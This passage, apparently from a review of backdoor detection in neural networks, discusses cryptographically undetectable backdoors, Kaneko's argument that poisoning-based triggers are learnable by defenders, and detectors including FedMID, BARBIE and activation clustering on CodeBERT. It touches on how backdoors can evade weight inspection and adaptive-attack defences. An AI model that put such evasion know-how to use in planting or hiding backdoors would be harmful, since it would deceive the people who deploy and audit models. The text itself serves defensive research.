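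A contrastive detector is an efficient algorithm, so the theorem applies to it. Suppose such a detector had an AUROC of 0.6 on these backdoors. Given an unknown network, a defender could honestly train a second one and check which gets the higher score. The unknown network would score higher 60% of the time if it were poisoned and 50% of the time if it were benign. This difference would distinguish poisoned networks from benign ones, which contradicts the theorem. Training the encoder on more examples doesn't help, as long as each backdoor has its own secret key and the number of examples is feasible.

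The result does not show that ordinary attacks are undetectable. The networks in the second and third constructions have a single hidden layer of random features, whereas most modern networks have hidden layers trained by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether these two backdoors can survive such training. They also say that attacks through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because earlier work had found spectral traces of them.

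*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) explains more generally why the cryptographic argument does not apply to ordinary data poisoning. If the rule that defines the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of training examples, the model has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

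Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on a single position in a sequence of numbers, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule mixed all positions in a way that is hard to learn, accuracy stayed at about 50% for both.

These results are about recovering the trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting a backdoor. They also assume that the defender has representative examples of inputs with and without the trigger. Someone with only an adapter file has no such examples, so the proof does not guarantee that a detector will find a trace of the backdoor in the parameters.

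### Detectors that run the model

A defender who can run the model can look for the effects of poisoning instead of its trace in the weights. FedMID applies this idea to federated learning. The server feeds the same random noise images to every participant's model and measures the distances between their representations at each layer. It then reduces the influence of models whose patterns of distances differ from the rest. Reordering the neurons does not change these distances, so permutation symmetry causes no problem.

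Across four image datasets and several attacks, FedMID had an average rank of 2.0 among 12 methods, and the next best had 4.9. But ranks can exaggerate small differences. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor worked 11.8% of the time with FedMID and 18.5% of the time with FedCPA, an earlier defence that compares parameters. On the other three datasets, the two rates differed by at most 0.1 percentage points. When attackers knew about FedMID and trained their models to resemble the global model internally, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an untargeted attack fell from 74.8% to 70.5%.

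Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, present a detector that can examine a single classifier, so it is closer to what a model repository needs. It splits the network at an internal layer and measures how strongly the internal features of one class dominate those of another. Let $v_b$ and $v_k$ be features that the rest of the network, $f_c$, assigns to classes $b$ and $k$. The relative competition score is the smallest $\beta$ for which

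$$f_c\big((1-\beta)v_b + \beta v_k\big) = k$$

A high score means the network keeps outputting $b$ until the mixture consists mostly of $v_k$. Backdoors can shift these scores in either direction. In a demonstration on CIFAR-10, a benign model's average scores for two classes were 0.52 and 0.44. In backdoored models, the average for the affected class was 0.65 with a trigger that works on every class, but 0.17 with a trigger that varies from image to image.

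That demonstration used real images, including ones with triggers, but the detector itself needs no images because it searches for suitable internal features by optimisation. In tests on over 10,000 models and 14 types of attack, BARBIE improved the average detection rate over seven earlier detectors by 11% to 43%, depending on the type of attack. Against attackers who tried to make the internal features of triggered and clean images look alike, it detected 99.98% of poisoned models on average.

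In the companion study of CodeBERT, the poisoned model's attention weights showed no clear sign of poisoning, but its activations on triggered inputs did. When Hussain and colleagues ran the model on clean and triggered code, many of the triggered examples fell into a single cluster of activations in the upper layers. The model's summary vectors also formed about five groups, matching the five kinds of trigger. However, this analysis requires triggered examples, and a defender who already has them has little need to test the model for poisoning.

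| Method | Runs the model | Inputs needed | Other requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average class weights (Fields and colleagues) | No | None | A classifier with more than two classes |
| FLGuard | No | None | A benign majority in each round |
| FedMID | Yes | Random noise | A benign majority |
| BARBIE | Yes | None | A classifier and a range of scores that count as benign |
| Activation clusters (Hussain and colleagues) | Yes | Clean and triggered examples | None |

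The extra access BARBIE needs is modest for someone who has downloaded a complete classifier. Testing a LoRA adapter would also require loading the base model, which may be thousands of times larger than the adapter. BARBIE's score compares a fixed set of classes, so it would need to be redesigned for models that write text.

Running a model does not always reveal more than reading its parameters. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find an input that activates the backdoor in the signature construction, but someone who inspects the network might recognise the signature check. For the two constructions that cannot be detected by reading the weights, running the model does not help, because the theorem already assumes the defender can run it.

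It is also unclear how well either kind of detector's results will carry over to larger models. *The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, while about 20% used the much harder ImageNet-1K. The defences it retested on harder datasets and stealthier attacks performed substantially worse. BARBIE's four datasets include MNIST and CIFAR-10, and its largest images come from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.
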